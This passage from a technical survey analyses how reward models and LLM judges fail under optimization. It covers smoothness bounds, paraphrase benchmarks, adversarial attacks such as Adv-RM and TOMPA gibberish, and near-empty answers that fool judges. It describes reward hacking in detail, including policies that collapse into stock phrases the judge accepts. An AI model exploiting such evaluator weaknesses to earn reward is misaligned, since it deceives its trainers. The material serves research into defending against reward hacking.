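Dong and colleagues limit the harm from merging by assuming that utility is smooth over text, which is the assumption that embeddings were supposed to replace. In the Lipschitz case of their lemma, each annotator's utility changes by at most $L_u$ per unit of a distance between texts, such as edit distance, and the embedding merges only responses within $\varepsilon$ of each other. The mean squared error that merging causes in the preference probabilities is then at most $L_u^2\varepsilon^2/4$. If one edit can change the utility by 8, this bound is 16 for $\varepsilon = 1$, which is uninformative because a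 squared difference between two probabilities can never exceed 1.

Coverage is also hard to achieve. Covering a ball of radius 1 in $k$ dimensions takes at least $4^k$ balls of radius 1/4, because each has $1/4^k$ of the volume. A million labeled examples are slightly too few for $k = 10$, and $k = 20$ takes about a trillion. Embeddings commonly have thousands of dimensions. Sensible responses to one prompt may occupy far fewer dimensions, so the problem is less severe than under edit distance, but a count based on sensible responses does not account for the others that an optimizer may find.

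### From text to embedding through self-attention

In a transformer, text reaches the last layer through repeated self-attention, which replaces the vector at each position with a linear map of a weighted average of the vectors at all positions. The weights come from a softmax over dot products between linearly mapped versions of the vectors. In most models that generate text, self-attention is masked, so each position can use only itself and earlier positions.

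Kim and colleagues proved that self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its input vectors can be arbitrarily large. An example with one number per position shows why. Suppose the inputs are 0, 10 and −10, and each position weights every input in proportion to the exponential of that input times its own. The position with input 0 weights all three equally, so its output is their mean, 0. If its input rises slightly, weight moves from −10 to 10. The output rises at a rate equal to the variance of the three inputs plus 1/3, which is 67, so an input change of 0.01 moves the output by about 0.67. With inputs of 0, 100 and −100 the rate is 6,667, and it grows without limit as the inputs spread out.

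No text can produce unlimited inputs. A fixed vocabulary has finitely many token vectors, and normalization layers rescale the vectors before they reach self-attention. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, therefore assume that every input vector has length at most $R$, a limit that depends only on the model's parameters. For masked self-attention with one set of weights and $n$ tokens, they prove

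$$\text{Lipschitz constant} \le \sqrt{3}\,\|V\|\,\Big(\|A\|^2 R^4 (n+1) + n\Big)^{1/2},$$

where $V$ is the matrix applied to the averaged vectors and $A$ combines the matrices behind the dot products. The bound grows with the square root of the length. With $\|V\| = 1$ and $\|A\|R^2 = 100$, it is about 1,740 for 100 tokens and 17,300 for 10,000. The growth rate is essentially the best possible for realistic lengths, because for unmasked self-attention with $V$ equal to the identity, some inputs reach a constant of at least $\sqrt{n-1}/2$.

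Castin and colleagues found that on excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland*, the local constant of attention layers in BERT, a 2018 transformer, grew roughly as $n^{1/4}$. On inputs they constructed to be difficult, it grew as $\sqrt{n}$. A hundredfold increase in length would therefore multiply the constant by about 3 on the excerpts and by 10 on the constructed inputs. The constructed inputs were vectors fed directly to the layer, and there may be no text that produces them. In the trained GPT-2 model, growth on real text could be faster than $\sqrt{n}$, apparently because longer inputs also had larger vectors.

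For a finite vocabulary, then, the result on unbounded inputs does not make a reward model infinitely sensitive. But the finite constant on bounded inputs adds little, because Lipschitz bounds are useful for small movements and replacing a token moves the input a long way. Suppose the vectors have length 15.5, about the average in one of the BERT models, and $\|V\| = 1$. A weighted average can't be longer than the longest vector in it, so the outputs at 100 positions can move by at most 310 in total, however the input changes. The Lipschitz bound of 1,740 improves on this only if the input moves by less than 0.18, while two unrelated vectors of length 15.5 are about 22 apart. Stacking layers makes the bound weaker still. If twelve layers each have a constant of 1,740, the constants multiply to about $10^{39}$, before counting the rest of the network.

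### Average and worst-case smoothness

Measurements usually look much better than these bounds, partly because they report averages. Suppose 9,999 of every 10,000 single-token substitutions change a score by 0.01 and the remaining one changes it by 5. The average change is about 0.0105, but the Lipschitz constant is at least 5. About 500 of the five million possible substitutions in a 100-token response cause the large change, and optimization favors those that raise the score.

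Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *TDRM*, present smoothness as a goal for process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Their method uses temporal-difference learning, in which the training target for one step depends partly on the model's own scores for later steps. They measured smoothness on 1,000 solutions by averaging

$$\frac{|V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)|}{d(s_t, s_{t+1})}$$

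over adjacent steps, where $V(s_t)$ is the score of the solution up to step $t$. The average was 0.274 for their model and 0.333 for a model with ordinary training.

Unlike a Lipschitz constant over text, this measure averages the ratios instead of taking their maximum, and it compares successive steps of one solution instead of alternative responses. Zhang and colleagues also describe $d$ as the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is not a distance because it equals 1 when the vectors point the same way. If two steps have a similarity of 0.99 and their scores differ by 0.5, the ratio is 0.51. Dividing by the cosine distance, 0.01, would give 50. A score that changes gradually is also not always right, since it should drop sharply at the step where a proof goes wrong.

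The method improved answer selection by up to 6.6% in best-of-n and 23.7% in tree search. It was much less reliable as the only reward in reinforcement learning, where average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell for four of eight models. A DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, for instance, fell from 65.3% to 59.7%. The same model reached 67.4% when the process reward was combined with a rule that checks the final answer, compared with 64.1% for the rule alone.

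The tests behind the smoothness assumption of *Entropy-informed Decoding* show a large gap between typical and extreme sensitivity. The researchers added small random shifts to the input vectors of 100 prompts and compared the change in the log-likelihood of a continuation with the total variation distance between the old and new next-token probabilities. A straight line fitted through the origin had a slope of 0.04, but the 95th percentile of the individual ratios was 1.5, almost 40 times as high. One shift in twenty had a ratio above 1.5, so a hundred independent shifts would include at least one of these with a probability of over 99%. Randomly shifted input vectors generally don't correspond to any text, and neither the slope nor the percentile bounds the ratio when an optimizer chooses the words.

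### Rewriting a response without changing its meaning

If a reward model is smooth in meaning, two texts that mean the same must get equal scores, because the distance between them is zero. A single exact paraphrase with a different score therefore refutes the smoothness assumption, however large the constant.

Rewriting often changes style a little, so a lower score may be fair. *reWordBench* therefore mainly tests whether a reward model still scores the better of two responses higher after similar changes to both. It applies 28 transformations to RewardBench, a standard set of response pairs. Some put the text in a harmless template, such as ten quotation marks on each side. Others imitate natural variation through paraphrases, typing errors or translation into Spanish and back. A third group targets particular subjects, such as by renaming the variables in a program.

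In tests of ten leading reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, accuracy fell across model types and sizes. In the mathematics pairs, every correct answer happened to appear in a LaTeX box and every wrong one under a heading. One transformation swapped the two formats, which lowered accuracy from above 95% to as little as 73%. Some of the more adversarial changes pushed accuracy below chance. Among the seven models that output a score directly, the one with the best original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations. Scores often changed a lot even when the ranking of the two answers stayed the same, so ranking accuracy understates the failure of smoothness.

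The researchers then tried to train the missing smoothness into a reward model. For each response $y$ with a human rating $s$, a language model wrote a paraphrase $\tilde y$, and training minimized the average of

$$\big(\hat r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(\hat r(x,y) - \hat r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

with $\alpha = 10$. The table compares this model with one trained on the ratings alone. The last column gives the accuracy lost to the paraphrase test only, in percentage points.

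| Subset | Standard training, original → transformed | Consistency training, original → transformed | Paraphrase loss, standard → consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% | 5.0 → 1.4 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% | 6.6 → 6.4 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% | 11.8 → 3.9 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% | 4.9 → 5.5 |

On Chat Hard, which contains conversations with subtle differences in quality, the overall drop in accuracy after the transformations shrank by about half, from 16.6 to 8.7 points. About half of that reduction came from higher accuracy on transformed text, and the rest from lower accuracy on the originals. On Safety, accuracy on transformed text was lower than with standard training.

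Training on paraphrases helped with typing errors, templates and other changes that the model had not seen in training, but on Chat Hard it barely reduced the loss caused by paraphrasing itself, possibly because training paraphrased only the responses, while the test also paraphrased the prompts. The penalty also controls only an average over the paraphrases that a language model wrote.

### Unequal scores for equally good answers

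Two responses can differ in meaning and still deserve the same score. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks for a winner at Wimbledon 2019. The reward model Skywork V1 gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, but −15.4 to Juan Sebastián Cabal and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles together. It gave −18.8 to Jack Sock, a wrong answer. No shift or rescaling can fix these scores, because Sock ranks above Farah.

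Viswanathan and colleagues call this oversensitivity and separate two abilities that ordinary accuracy tests mix or ignore. Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two responses scores higher by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Specificity is the probability that two equally good responses score within $\varepsilon$ of each other. On the Wimbledon question with a tolerance of 3, Skywork V1 had a discriminative ability of 83.3% but a specificity of 25%.

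Their main theorem shows that these abilities can conflict even in a reward model that never ranks a worse response above a better one. Responses have a true quality of 0 or 1, and the proxy adds noise spread evenly over a range as wide as the gap between the two average scores. With $\varepsilon$ measured in units of that gap,

$$\text{discriminative ability} = 1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \varepsilon(2 - \varepsilon).$$

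A tolerance of zero gives perfect discriminative ability and no specificity. The average of the two is highest, at 5/6, when $\varepsilon = 2/3$, where discriminative ability is 7/9 and specificity is 8/9. Replacing each score with 0 or 1 instead, depending on which side of the midpoint it falls, makes both perfect.

The theorem assumes that the noise never exceeds half the gap in quality, which bounds the uniform error. The response with the highest raw score then already has the highest quality, so fully optimizing the raw score does no harm. The theorem explains wasted effort on irrelevant differences, but not how bad responses come to score highest.

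Rounding also removes the raw score's smoothness in the embedding, because two responses with almost identical embeddings can fall on opposite sides of the threshold and get scores of 0 and 1.

In practice nobody knows the right thresholds. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them by Monte Carlo dropout. They run the reward model four times, randomly switching off 2% of its units each time, to get a rough standard deviation for each score. They then treat the scores as normally distributed and calculate the probability that two scores differ by less than a margin $\Delta$. They group responses so that this probability exceeds a required level for every pair in a group, and replace each response's score with its group's rank.

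The margin for Skywork V1 was 10, and the required probability was 80%. Scores of 3 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 2, are within 10 of each other with a probability of 99.8%, so the responses can share a group. For scores of 3 and 12 with the same standard deviations, the probability is 64%, so they cannot. Because the ranks depend on the other responses in the batch, the same response can get a different reward in another batch. The reward is therefore no longer a fixed function of the text, so its Lipschitz constant is undefined.

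On a benchmark of questions with several correct answers, grouping raised the specificity of the reward model Skywork V1 from 42.4% to 52.5% but lowered its discriminative ability from 99.2% to 97.4%. Grouping also raised the specificity of GRM, another reward model, from 41.4% to 78.5%, but lowered its discriminative ability from 97.0% to 82.6%.

To test whether this matters for training, the researchers built a reward model from preference pairs, 80% of which favored following instructions and 20% of which favored hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on the raw scores filled its answers with hedges and then got worse at following instructions. A policy trained on grouped scores hedged less and kept its performance.

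They also trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters against four existing reward models, at two strengths of KL penalty, and tested it on following instructions and on two sets of mathematics problems. Grouping was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons and never significantly worse. With only three runs per setting, though, a large drop can still count as "not significantly worse". In one setting, average accuracy fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because a single run collapsed.

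These results qualify the finding of Razin and colleagues that high reward variance speeds up training. Variance helps when it separates good responses from bad ones, but variance among equally good responses gives the policy something irrelevant to learn.

### A penalty based on the similarity of tokens

The penalty for leaving the reference policy can also depend on similarity. KL divergence compares the probabilities that two policies give to the same token and ignores how tokens relate to one another. If the reference policy always writes "cat", a policy that always writes "kitten" and one that always writes "table" both have an infinite divergence from it.

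*Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL with a Wasserstein distance. This distance measures how much probability must move between tokens to turn one distribution into another, with each move weighted by the distance between the two tokens' embeddings in the reference policy, and it takes the smallest possible total. If "kitten" lies 0.5 from "cat" and "table" lies 3 away, moving all the probability from "cat" to "kitten" gives a distance of 0.5, and moving it all to "table" gives 3. Computing this exactly over the whole vocabulary would take too long, so the method uses a smoothed approximation restricted to likely tokens and near neighbors, which lengthens each training step by 2.5%.

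With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, GPT-4 preferred the results to those of KL training in 60.8% of comparisons on summaries and 61.6% on dialogue. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the figure for summaries was 53.2%. These win rates do not measure how the reward error varies with the embedding, which a guarantee would depend on.

The condition for a guarantee can be stated exactly. Let $Q(s,t)$ be the average reward error of the finished response if the text so far is $s$, the next token is $t$ and the reference policy writes the rest. The rise in average error from the reference policy to a new policy $\pi$ is then a sum over positions:

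$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e] = \mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_n \Big( \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_n)}\, Q(s_n,t) - \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_n)}\, Q(s_n,t) \Big).$$

Suppose that for every text $s$, $Q(s,t)$ changes by at most $L_Q$ per unit of distance between token embeddings. The average of such a function can differ between two distributions by at most $L_Q$ times their Wasserstein distance. Adding up the positions gives

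$$\text{gain in true reward} \ge \text{gain in proxy reward} - L_Q W,$$

where $W$ is the expected sum of the Wasserstein distances along the new policy's responses. This is the quantity that the method penalizes, apart from its approximations. With $L_Q = 0.5$ and $W = 2$, a gain of 3 points in proxy reward guarantees at least 2 points of true reward. If the penalty per unit of $W$ is at least $L_Q$, the optimal policy is never worse than the reference policy in true reward. The reference policy pays no penalty, so the optimal policy's proxy gain must at least cover its own penalty, and that penalty is at least as large as the rise in error.

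The dosing example shows why $L_Q$ may be too large to use. Tokens that appear in similar contexts, such as numbers, tend to have similar embeddings. If "5" and "50" lie 0.5 apart and the proxy scores both doses alike, the errors differ by 8 and $L_Q$ is at least 16. With a penalty that strong and a ten-point scale, the penalty for moving probability to any token more than 0.63 away exceeds the largest possible gain. Na and colleagues chose their penalty strength by searching for values at which training remained stable, not by estimating $L_Q$.

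The Wasserstein penalty also gives weaker protection than KL against text that the reference policy almost never writes. KL heavily penalizes a policy that often writes such text, but the Wasserstein penalty for using a very rare token is small if the token's embedding is close to that of a common one.

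## High scores for bad text far from the training data

In a distant failure, a reward model gives a high score to a bad response unlike anything in its training data. This can happen without violating any Lipschitz condition, because the score can rise a little with each of many edits. A local failure, in which a small edit changes the score a lot, does violate the smoothness conditions on text.

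A bias toward long responses is a simple example. Suppose a reward model scores every response correctly except that it adds 0.01 points per token. One edit changes the error by at most 0.01, compared with 0.1 in the earlier examples. Yet a worthless response padded to 2,000 tokens gains 20 points. The covering argument doesn't rule this out, because its bound on the error grows in proportion to the distance from the nearest labeled example.

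The typing errors and harmless templates in *reWordBench* mostly expose local failures. To find distant ones, researchers let an optimizer search for them.

### A policy trained to find errors

Two reward models trained on the same comparisons in different orders tend to disagree most on unfamiliar text. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses this disagreement in an attack called Adv-RM. The attack uses reinforcement learning to train an ordinary chat model with 8 billion parameters to write responses that the target reward model scores above its average for the prompt, while a second reward model scores them as low as possible.

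In the main test, the target reward model also had 8 billion parameters, and the gold reward model had 70 billion. By the strict criterion, an attack succeeded if the target scored the response above the average ordinary response and the gold model scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below. Adv-RM succeeded on 100% of test prompts. Replacing words with synonyms succeeded on none, even with 50 attempts per prompt. Training a policy on the target's score alone, for three times the best number of steps, succeeded on 1.3%.

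Word substitution's success rate of zero does not show that the target is smooth, because swapping synonyms in an average response usually leaves an average response, which can hardly meet the gold model's half of the criterion. Under a looser criterion, which only requires the two reward models to rank a pair of responses in opposite order, word substitution succeeded on 19% of prompts. Local failures were therefore fairly common, but the large errors appeared in newly written text.

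Bukharin and colleagues then used the looser criterion to attack three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Human annotators judged the attack successful in 100%, 83% and 79% of the samples. Language models used as judges were less consistent. For the 70-billion-parameter model, one judge confirmed 71% of the attacks and another 24%, perhaps because the attacks worked on the judges too. One reward model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to long text with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Attacks on one model worked weakly or not at all on the others.

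The same experiments tested disagreement between reward models as a measure of uncertainty, which Buckman and colleagues' pessimistic approach would need. Disagreement had almost no correlation with the gold score on ordinary responses (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 on responses produced by the attack. A penalty for disagreement would therefore add noise to the scores of ordinary text but could help against failures far from the training data.

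To repair the target, the researchers added about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each ranking an ordinary response above an attack, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. RLHF could then run for about three times as many steps before reward hacking set in, or two to three times as many in the tests with real preference data. The best gold score during training rose only slightly, so the gain was mainly in stability. The procedure took three times as much computation as standard RLHF.

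The attack stopped working, but this does not guarantee that the reward model no longer overrates bad responses. Adv-RM looks for disagreement between two reward models, so it misses any bad response that both overrate, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. Adding many more than 1,000 attack examples made the results worse, possibly because the examples were too similar to one another.

### Gibberish that outscores good answers

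Adv-RM's policy mostly wrote recognizable language. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack, TOMPA, without that restriction. A language model writes a response, and a fixed mapping replaces its tokens with others, so the result is no longer language. The reward model scores the resulting text, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise the score. The attack needs the reward model's scores but not its weights, and it uses no KL penalty.

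The experiments tested two kinds of mapping on two 8-billion-parameter reward models, one built on Llama and one on Qwen. The Llama model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark. For each of 100 prompts, the experiments compared eight attack responses with an answer by GPT-5.

| Text | Llama model, mean score | Above the GPT-5 answer | Qwen model, mean score | Above the GPT-5 answer |
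|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | | +8.12 | |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Optimized gibberish, vocabulary mismatch | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Optimized gibberish, random permutation | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

The reward models gave low scores to random tokens and to the permuted text before training, which averaged −18.15 on the Llama model. High-scoring gibberish is rare, but an optimizer with access only to the scores can find it for nearly every prompt. A benchmark of ordinary responses will almost certainly contain none.

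### How smooth a fooled reward model can be

How steep must a reward model be for this attack to work? On the Llama model, the permuted gibberish scores 47.2 points above random tokens. Both kinds of text can have up to 2,048 tokens, and two such texts with almost no tokens in common are about 2,048 edits apart. The average slope between them is

$$\frac{43.78 - (-3.42)}{2{,}048} \approx 0.023 \text{ points per token.}$$

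A function this smooth can indeed produce both scores. Let $g$ be one of the gibberish responses and define

$$f(y) = 43.78 - 0.023\,\text{dist}(y, g).$$

By the triangle inequality, $f$ has a Lipschitz constant of 0.023 under edit distance. It gives $g$ a score of 43.78 and any text 2,048 edits away a score of −3.3. A Lipschitz constant of 0.023 therefore would not prevent the attack.

The calculation is approximate. The random sequences have exactly 2,048 tokens, but the gibberish may have fewer. The reward model also retokenizes the decoded text, so its token count may differ. The scores are averages over prompts and responses, not the scores of one pair. Most importantly, 0.023 is only the smallest constant that fits two average scores, and the reward model's own constant must be larger.

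Another of Zhang and colleagues' tests shows that the score climbs unevenly. They truncated the gibberish produced by the vocabulary mismatch to various lengths and scored each version. Up to 1,792 tokens, the mean score stayed below that of the GPT-5 answers. Between 1,792 and 2,048 tokens, it rose from about 7 to above 30, an average of at least 0.09 per token. Even over this stretch, the steepest they measured, the score seems to change little per edit.

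A developer could block the attack by forcing the constant still lower. If random tokens score −3.42, a constant below 20.9/2,048, or about 0.010, prevents any text within 2,048 edits of them from reaching the GPT-5 average of 17.48. But any two 100-token answers would then score within about one point of each other, a twentieth of the difference between a GPT-5 answer and random tokens, so the scores would hardly distinguish a good short answer from a bad one.

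Real reward models are, and have to be, far less smooth than this on short text. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model, with 2 billion parameters, scored "LOVE" more than 14 points above the worst words. Any two of these answers differ by one token substitution, so the model's Lipschitz constant is at least 14 per token edit. Much of that sensitivity is correct, because the one word is the whole answer.

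### Stable scores for wrong solutions

A reward model can also pass a test of local stability and still fail badly under optimization. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) examined process reward models for mathematics, which give scores between 0 and 1. Rephrasing a solution or changing its wordiness moved the score by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. Yet policies trained on competition problems to maximize these scores reached scores above 0.9 while solving fewer than 4% of the problems. The researchers attribute 43% of the gain in reward to style.

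The models' scores were stable partly because they were insensitive to changes that matter. When the researchers paired a solution with an unrelated question, the Skywork model's score typically fell by about 0.8, as it should, but a Qwen model's score barely changed. When solutions contained invented assumptions, the Qwen model often cut the score to nearly zero but still gave many of them high scores.

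They also searched for sequences of up to 100 tokens that raise the scores of wrong solutions. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95, and the same sequences also raised scores on new problems. The scores stayed high when the researchers altered the sequence slightly. This local stability helps the attacker, because an optimizer can find a wide peak more easily than a narrow one.

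This search mostly failed against the two larger models. The 7-billion-parameter Skywork model's average score rose only from 0.29 to 0.35, and the Qwen model's fell from 0.66 to 0.44. The Qwen model gives a solution the score of its worst step, and Tiwari and colleagues suggest that raising one step's score lowered the scores of others. But a policy trained on the Qwen model's scores learned to exploit them in a different way, by writing very little, since a solution with almost no content has almost no steps that can be wrong.

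### Near-empty answers that judges accept

Some developers replace the reward model with a generative judge, a language model that takes a question, a response and a reference answer, and outputs "yes" if the response matches the reference. The policy receives a reward of 1 for a "yes" and 0 otherwise. Such a judge seems hard to fool because it can compare the response with the right answer.

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges current at the time ten responses that contain no answer, such as a lone punctuation mark or a stock phrase that announces a solution. They tested each response on five sets of questions in mathematics and general reasoning. The table gives the share of questions on which a judge accepted such a response, and the judge's agreement with people on 500 ordinary responses. Agreement is measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1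 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Average false positive rate | Highest rate for any response and question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Retrained judge, 7 billion | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

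A judge's agreement with people on ordinary responses is a poor guide to how often it fails in this way. GPT-4o and the retrained judge agree with people equally well, but GPT-4o accepts empty answers over a hundred times as often as the retrained judge does. The larger Qwen judge is more accurate than the smaller one but much easier to fool. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges sometimes solve the question themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. Consistent with this, removing the question from the prompt lowered the average rate at which the 72-billion-parameter judge accepted empty answers on grade-school math from 88% to zero. It helped much less on general reasoning, where a judge often needs the question. Asking judges to reason first and taking a majority vote did not reliably help, and it raised the smaller Qwen judge's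 average rate from 12.6% to 40.4%.

A near-empty answer is hundreds of edits away from a worked solution, so these failures are distant. Some are also local. On grade-school math, GPT-4o accepted one punctuation mark as the answer to 24.4% of the questions and a different one to 0.3%, so replacing a single character reversed its verdict on at least 24% of the questions.

To train the more robust judge, the researchers took the first sentence from each of 20,000 solutions written by a language model, labeled these sentences as wrong, and added them to 160,000 existing examples. None of the ten test responses was among the additions, so the judge had generalized beyond the specific examples it was trained to reject. But *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) later used a wider, automated search to find many more inputs of this kind, including some that the retrained judge accepts.

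### The uniform error is not small

The reward models in these experiments cannot reasonably be assumed to have a small uniform error. If TOMPA's gibberish and random tokens are equally worthless as answers, their true rewards are the same, but their proxy scores on the Llama model differ by 47.2 on average. So for at least one prompt, two texts have errors that differ by at least 47.2. At least one of those errors must have a magnitude of 23.6 or more, whatever constant is added to every score.

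The scores of the average GPT-5 answer and random tokens differ by only 20.9 points. With $E = 23.6$, the guarantee that an optimizer loses at most $2E$ allows a loss of 47.2 points, more than twice that difference. In Mroueh's bound for best-of-16, the error term alone is about 37 points.

Clipping the scores doesn't make the guarantee useful. If a developer caps all scores at 17.48, the GPT-5 average, the gibberish ties with good answers, and the errors on gibberish and random tokens still differ by 20.9 points. The uniform error is therefore at least half that, 10.45, and the guarantee allows a loss of 20.9 points. For a judge that outputs 0 or 1, accepting a single wrong answer already makes the uniform error 1, the largest possible.

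Retraining removes the errors that an attack has found, but it can't establish that the uniform error is small, which would require checking every text. Such a check is possible only for tiny sets of responses, such as the one-token answers that Christian and colleagues scored. They still found clear errors. For example, the 2-billion-parameter model gave a plain word for an ethnic group about the same score as "killers".

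### Whether a policy would write such text

A defender of these reward models can concede that the uniform error is large but argue that it doesn't matter in practice, because a guarantee doesn't have to cover text that no policy will ever produce. The reference policy may give a string of gibberish such a low probability that the KL penalty for producing it would outweigh its high reward.

TOMPA does little to refute this. It shows that high-scoring gibberish exists and that reinforcement learning can find it from scores alone, even when the starting text scores very badly. But the language model in the attack never has to write the gibberish, since the mapping produces it from other tokens. An ordinary policy would have to write it directly, starting from a model that almost never does. The attack also ran without a KL penalty, so it doesn't show whether a normal training run would ever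 reach such text.

Adv-RM is better evidence because its policy started from an ordinary chat model, wrote its responses without any scrambling and took about as much computation as a normal RLHF run. Ordinary training methods can therefore produce bad, high-scoring text. But Adv-RM also used a second reward model to steer the policy toward such text. When the policy was trained only to raise the target's score, just 1.3% of its attacks met the strict criterion, and it often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Human annotators confirmed 18% to 24% of the attacks from this plain optimization against the three leading reward models. Neither paper reports the KL divergence between its attack policy and the starting model, so we can't tell whether a given KL penalty would have stopped either attack.

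Other training runs reached distant failures without any attacker. Zhao and colleagues discovered their judge's weakness by accident, when a run with a 7-billion-parameter policy and a KL penalty of 0.01 collapsed. The policy eventually gave the same two-word phrase as its entire answer to 94% of new questions, and the judge rated about 90% of its answers correct. The KL divergence surged during the collapse, so the penalty was too weak to prevent it. In similar experiments by Li and colleagues, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed in this way, mostly into empty responses, while none of the ten runs with a hardened judge collapsed.

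*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the same kind of collapse with a process reward model trained on labeled solution steps. After about 30 iterations, a 7-billion-parameter policy began producing empty or extremely short responses, and its KL divergence rose sharply. The collapse disappeared when the reward model was trained on the same solutions with labels from another process reward model. The score of an empty response thus depended on the labels people had given to quite different text.

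Optimization can also reach reward model errors without training the policy. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives a best-of-n example in which a long, incorrect math solution scored higher than 99.8% of all scored responses. A separate measure of familiarity flagged the solution as unlike the training data, even though the reference policy had written it.

These cases show that a response can be far from the labeled examples without being improbable under the reference policy. Language models often begin a solution with a stock phrase, so a policy can earn the judge's reward just by learning to stop there. TOMPA's gibberish, by contrast, would require thousands of unlikely choices in a row. The reply may therefore hold for gibberish, but it fails for bad responses that a policy can easily produce.

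## Tails of the reward error and bounds from KL divergence

The uniform error weights every string equally, even gibberish that no policy is likely to write. KL divergence is larger when a policy favors text that the reference policy rarely produces, so a bound based on KL can hold despite large errors on very unlikely text. It requires no smoothness assumption, only a limit on how often large errors occur under the reference policy.

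### A bound from the tails of the error

Fix a prompt and let $\bar e$ be the average reward error under the reference policy. The error is sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma$ if

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[e^{s(e(x,y)-\bar e)}\Big] \le \frac{s^2\sigma^2}{2} \quad \text{for every real } s.$$

A normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ meets this condition exactly. For other distributions, $\sigma$ is at least the standard deviation and can be much larger. With $\sigma = 0.5$, at most about one response in 3,000 can have an error more than 2 points above average.

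The Donsker-Varadhan formula turns this condition into a bound. For any function $f$ of the response,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[f] \le \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^f\big] + \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This follows from the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective. If $f$ is the reward and the penalty has strength 1, the optimal policy brings the objective to $\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^f]$, and no other policy can do better. Setting $f = s(e - \bar e)$ for a positive $s$ and dividing by $s$ gives

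$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] - \bar e \le \frac{s\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{s}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $s = \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. Therefore

$$\text{gain in true reward} \ge \text{gain in proxy reward} - \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

For best-of-100, the divergence is at most $\log 100 - 99/100 = 3.62$ nats. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the average error rises by at most 1.34 points. If the proxy scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, best-of-100 raises them by 2.51 on average, so the true reward rises by at least 1.16. The true reward would rise by 1.88 if the error were normal and independent of it. The guaranteed rise is smaller because the bound also covers optimizers that select for the error itself. Picking the largest of 100 normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 would raise the average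 error by 1.25, close to the limit of 1.34.

The proof doesn't compare two texts or require the error to be independent of the true reward. But $\sigma$ is hard to measure. Suppose the proxy is right except on one response in a million, which it overrates by 20 points. The standard deviation of the error is only 0.02, while the smallest valid $\sigma$ is 3.8. A policy within 3.62 nats of the reference policy can produce such responses 31% of the time, which raises the average error by 6.1 points. A test on 10,000 responses would have a 99% chance of missing the problem.

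A small uniform error also implies light tails. If no error exceeds $E$ in size, Hoeffding's lemma gives $\sigma \le E$, so the average error rises by at most $E\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. This improves on the earlier limit of $2E$ when the divergence is below 2 nats.

### Mroueh's limits on the gain

Mroueh applied the same argument to the proxy reward itself. If the proxy reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma_r$ under the reference policy, no policy can raise its average by more than $\sigma_r\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, whatever the training algorithm. This matches the square-root growth of proxy reward in experiments such as that of Gao and colleagues. The same form of bound holds with the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, if the proxy reward is sub-Gaussian under the optimized policy, with $\sigma_r$ now the parameter under that policy.

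Somewhat heavier tails add a term. A sub-gamma distribution has tails between those of a normal and an exponential distribution, and satisfies

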